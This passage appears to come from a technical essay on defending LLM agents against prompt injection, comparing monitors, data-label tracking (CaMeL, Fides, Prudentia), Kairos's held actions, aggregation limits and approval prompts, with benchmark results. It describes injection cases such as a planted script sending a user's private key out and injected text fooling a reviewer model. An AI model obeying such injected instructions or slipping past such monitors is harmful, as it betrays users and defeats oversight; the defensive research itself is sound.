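Adding a deadline makes the third rule a safety property, because if the customer hasn't been paid within five days, the rule has clearly been broken. But stopping the agent on day six wouldn't pay the customer. Schneider therefore claims that every enforceable policy is a safety property, not that a monitor can enforce every safety property.

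The fourth rule is about information flow. Monitors described as preventing such flow enforce a stricter rule, such as the second, which also forbids some harmless messages.

A monitor could catch the collection note without exceeding Schneider's limit. When the agent asks to send the file at step 3, the read and the write have already happened, so a monitor that recorded them could refuse the third call. The ordinary authorisation check fails because it keeps no record of the first two calls.

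### Rules that remember earlier calls

The simplest remedy is to have the check record what the agent has done. Basin et al. (2012) note that Schneider's monitors can enforce access rules based on a program's history. For the table's second rule, the check needs to record only whether the agent has read payment details. Erlingsson and Schneider built a similar rule about reading files into programs.

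This rule blocks the bad note, but it also blocks a harmless one if the agent opened the full record first. The company could reduce the problem by giving the agent a separate tool that returns only the address.

Rules that depend on earlier events can also control order and repetition. For example, the company could require the depot to scan a returned parcel before the agent refunds it, and allow only one refund per parcel. Systems that track data don't automatically enforce such rules. *APPA* (2026) compares its own design with Fides, Costa and colleagues' data-tracking system, and reports that the Fides policies in its tests didn't encode order, exactly-once or exact-recipient rules. That finding applies only to those policies, and Costa and colleagues say Fides could easily be extended to check the whole history of calls.

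Schneider's monitors have to decide as soon as the program proposes a step. A monitor that can hold a step and release it later can enforce more policies, and Hempel and colleagues built Kairos on this idea. In their example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the web. The guide's instructions include installing a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code.

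1. The policy can't vouch for the script, because it came from an untrusted page. Many legitimate projects install such scripts, though, so the monitor holds the change instead of refusing it.
2. The agent continues on a copy of the files that includes the script.
3. The agent saves a version of the code. The script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address, which the policy doesn't allow.
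4. A second model reviews what happened and discards the script. The real files never changed.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, Kairos cut successful attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as it did without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues set Kairos to refuse every doubtful action instead of holding it, security was about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

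The monitor can hold an outgoing payment, but it must decide immediately on a request if the agent needs the answer to continue. The second model can also make mistakes. In a separate test, an attacker who rewrote the injections over several rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model mistook the injected text for part of what the user had authorised.

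### Tracking data from source to destination

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, and Fides both attach labels to data. A label records whether an outsider could have written the data and who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label at least as strict as either:

*ℓ*(*z*) = *ℓ*(*x*) ⊔ *ℓ*(*y*), for any *z* made from *x* and *y*.

When two pieces of data are combined, ⊔ keeps only the readers on both lists. Suppose staff, the customer and the courier may read the address, but only staff and the customer may read the payment details. A note containing both has the label {staff, customer}, so the system won't send it to the courier.

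Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for Fides to apply before a tool call.

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call may run only if the agent decided on it without reading untrusted data.
- **Permitted flow.** A message may go out only if every recipient may read everything in it.

The first rule covers the injected request that ordinary authorisation lets through. Because the model decided to refund the kettle after reading the untrusted leaflet, the system would block the refund even though the customer was entitled to it.

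Labels alone would stop most useful work, because everything the model wrote after reading one untrusted email would also count as untrusted. CaMeL and Fides therefore store untrusted text in a variable and show the model that plans the task only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and extract what the task needs. CaMeL fixes its plan before any tool results arrive. Fides lets the planning model read a variable's contents, but this makes the model's whole context untrusted and restricts what it may do next.

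Suppose a customer attaches a repair report and asks for a refund if the report shows a fault. The Fides design could handle this request in four steps.

1. A tool opens the report and stores the text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the second model whether the report describes a fault. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model opens this one-word answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it requests the refund, using the order number from the company's database.

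A policy can permit step 4 because the report contributed only a "yes" or a "no". A forged report could still produce a false "yes", but it couldn't change the order number or the amount.

### Results for CaMeL and Fides

In the original tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues judged these to be scoring errors.

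A later paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describes Prudentia, an agent built on Fides. Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can look for a plan the checks will allow. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once, such as a trusted colleague's email listing ten jobs, instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it.

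The most recent CaMeL results come from other researchers who ran it for comparison with their own systems. Hempel and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run on the same benchmark. The table shows these results next to those for Fides and Prudentia on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models and set-ups differ, so only rows from the same test are directly comparable.

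| System | Tested by | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Fides, no human approvals | Kolluri and colleagues | None, by design | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, no human approvals | Kolluri and colleagues | None, by design | 59.1% |

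Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction "comparatively modest". The difference may come from whether CaMeL's policy checks were on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning them on cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed to 18 of 48 with each of the two models tested, because the restrictions made many tasks impossible.

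Kolluri and colleagues also consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if the system blocks an action that a person could have approved, while the undefended agent may do anything without asking. In their tests, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed only 24.3% of tasks without needing any approvals. Over all the tasks it completed, it needed 48.2 approvals on average, compared with 18.8 for Fides. But once approvals are allowed, their claim that no attack succeeds depends on a person rejecting every injected action, which Anthropic's study of testers makes doubtful.

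Labels also follow only data that the agent passes along directly. Suppose the agent books morning collections for customers who paid by card and afternoon collections for everyone else. The courier could work out from the collection times who paid by card, even though no message contains payment data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every outside action once the agent had read anything confidential.

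Tracking can't catch a mistake based on trusted data. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, a user asked an agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent picked a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, because the agent had seen only trusted fields such as amounts and dates.

### Limits on totals

Some combinations of actions are harmful only because of their total size. Suppose a customer gets full refunds on ten $90 orders in a month. She owns every order and each refund is below $100, so $900 goes out without a supervisor's approval. The policy function adds up refunds within an order but not across orders.

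The company could add a condition for each customer,

*R* + *a* ≤ *L*,

where *R* is the amount refunded to her in the past 30 days, *a* is the new refund and *L* is the limit. If *L* is $300, the first three refunds come to $270 and go through. The fourth would bring the total to $360, so a supervisor has to approve it.

A monitor can enforce this rule easily, since it depends only on past refunds and the current request. Deciding what to add up is harder. A total for each customer misses a fraudster who has ten accounts. A total for each agent would catch the ten accounts but has the same drawback as the daily budget discussed earlier. For information, there may be no obvious unit to count. Looking up one customer's address is routine, but a thousand lookups produce a mailing list that the company would never have agreed to release.

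Surapani and colleagues call these limits aggregation bounds. After reviewing 89 sources, they list them among the main unresolved gaps in authorisation for agents.

### Prompts that show the consequence

A supervisor could catch the bad collection note, but a prompt that reads "send return-51904.txt to the courier" gives them no reason to refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that also shows where the file came from. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor.

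Their prompt has four parts.

1. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
2. It names the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a log that the agent can't edit.
3. It states the combined effect in one place: the agent made this file from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give the file to the auditor.
4. It links this statement to the recorded steps behind it, and shows any gaps in the record as gaps.

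The prompt doesn't label the action a violation. The reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The third and fourth versions differed only in how they arranged the same facts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
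|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to tell. After statistical adjustment, the fourth version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With either version, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

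The volunteers also had an easier job than a supervisor would. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. The consequence statements they saw were also correct, whereas a real system has to work out the consequence itself. In a separate test, the monitor behind the prompt detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of which files came from which sources, the monitor detected 48 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69.

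The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open models, this cut the hostile runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. At the support desk, the supervisor would then review only the few files whose origin the monitor couldn't establish.

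### Layers that fail together

A company can require an action to pass several checks. Schneider's analysis implies that monitors used together enforce every rule that each would enforce alone. But if the checks can make mistakes, the benefit of adding a second one depends on whether it misses the same actions as the first.

In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the automated reviewer missed 11% and people missed 86%. If their errors were independent, both would miss

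0.11 × 0.86 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5% of the commands. If people also approved every command that the reviewer missed, the figure would be 11%, and the second check would add nothing. The real figure was 110 of 1,053, or 10.4%, which is closer to the second case. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

A better prompt would help only if people then caught commands that the reviewer missed. Suppose it cut people's miss rate to 24%, roughly the rate for Hossain and colleagues' best version. About 2.6% of the commands would then get past both checks if their errors were independent, but the figure could still be 11% if the errors had a shared cause.

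Two checks can also rely on the same information, just as a supervisor and an agent can both rely on the order database. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the automatic block and the approval prompt use the same record of where files came from. If the monitor doesn't record that the agent copied payment details into the collection note, it won't block the file, and the prompt won't warn the supervisor either.

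Each layer also refuses some legitimate requests. If three checks each wrongly refuse 1% of valid refunds, and their errors are independent, together they refuse about 3% (1 − 0.99³). A desk that receives 1,000 valid requests a day would wrongly refuse about 30 of them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) shows that an added layer can do more harm than good. In a small banking test, two current models resisted all 20 attacks without any defence. Adding a strict list of permitted payees reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

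A new layer is therefore most useful when it relies on evidence that the existing layers lack. The refund company could use the depot's scan of the returned parcel. If the refund service required that scan before paying, it would stop the refund that the leaflet caused, because nobody had sent the kettle back.
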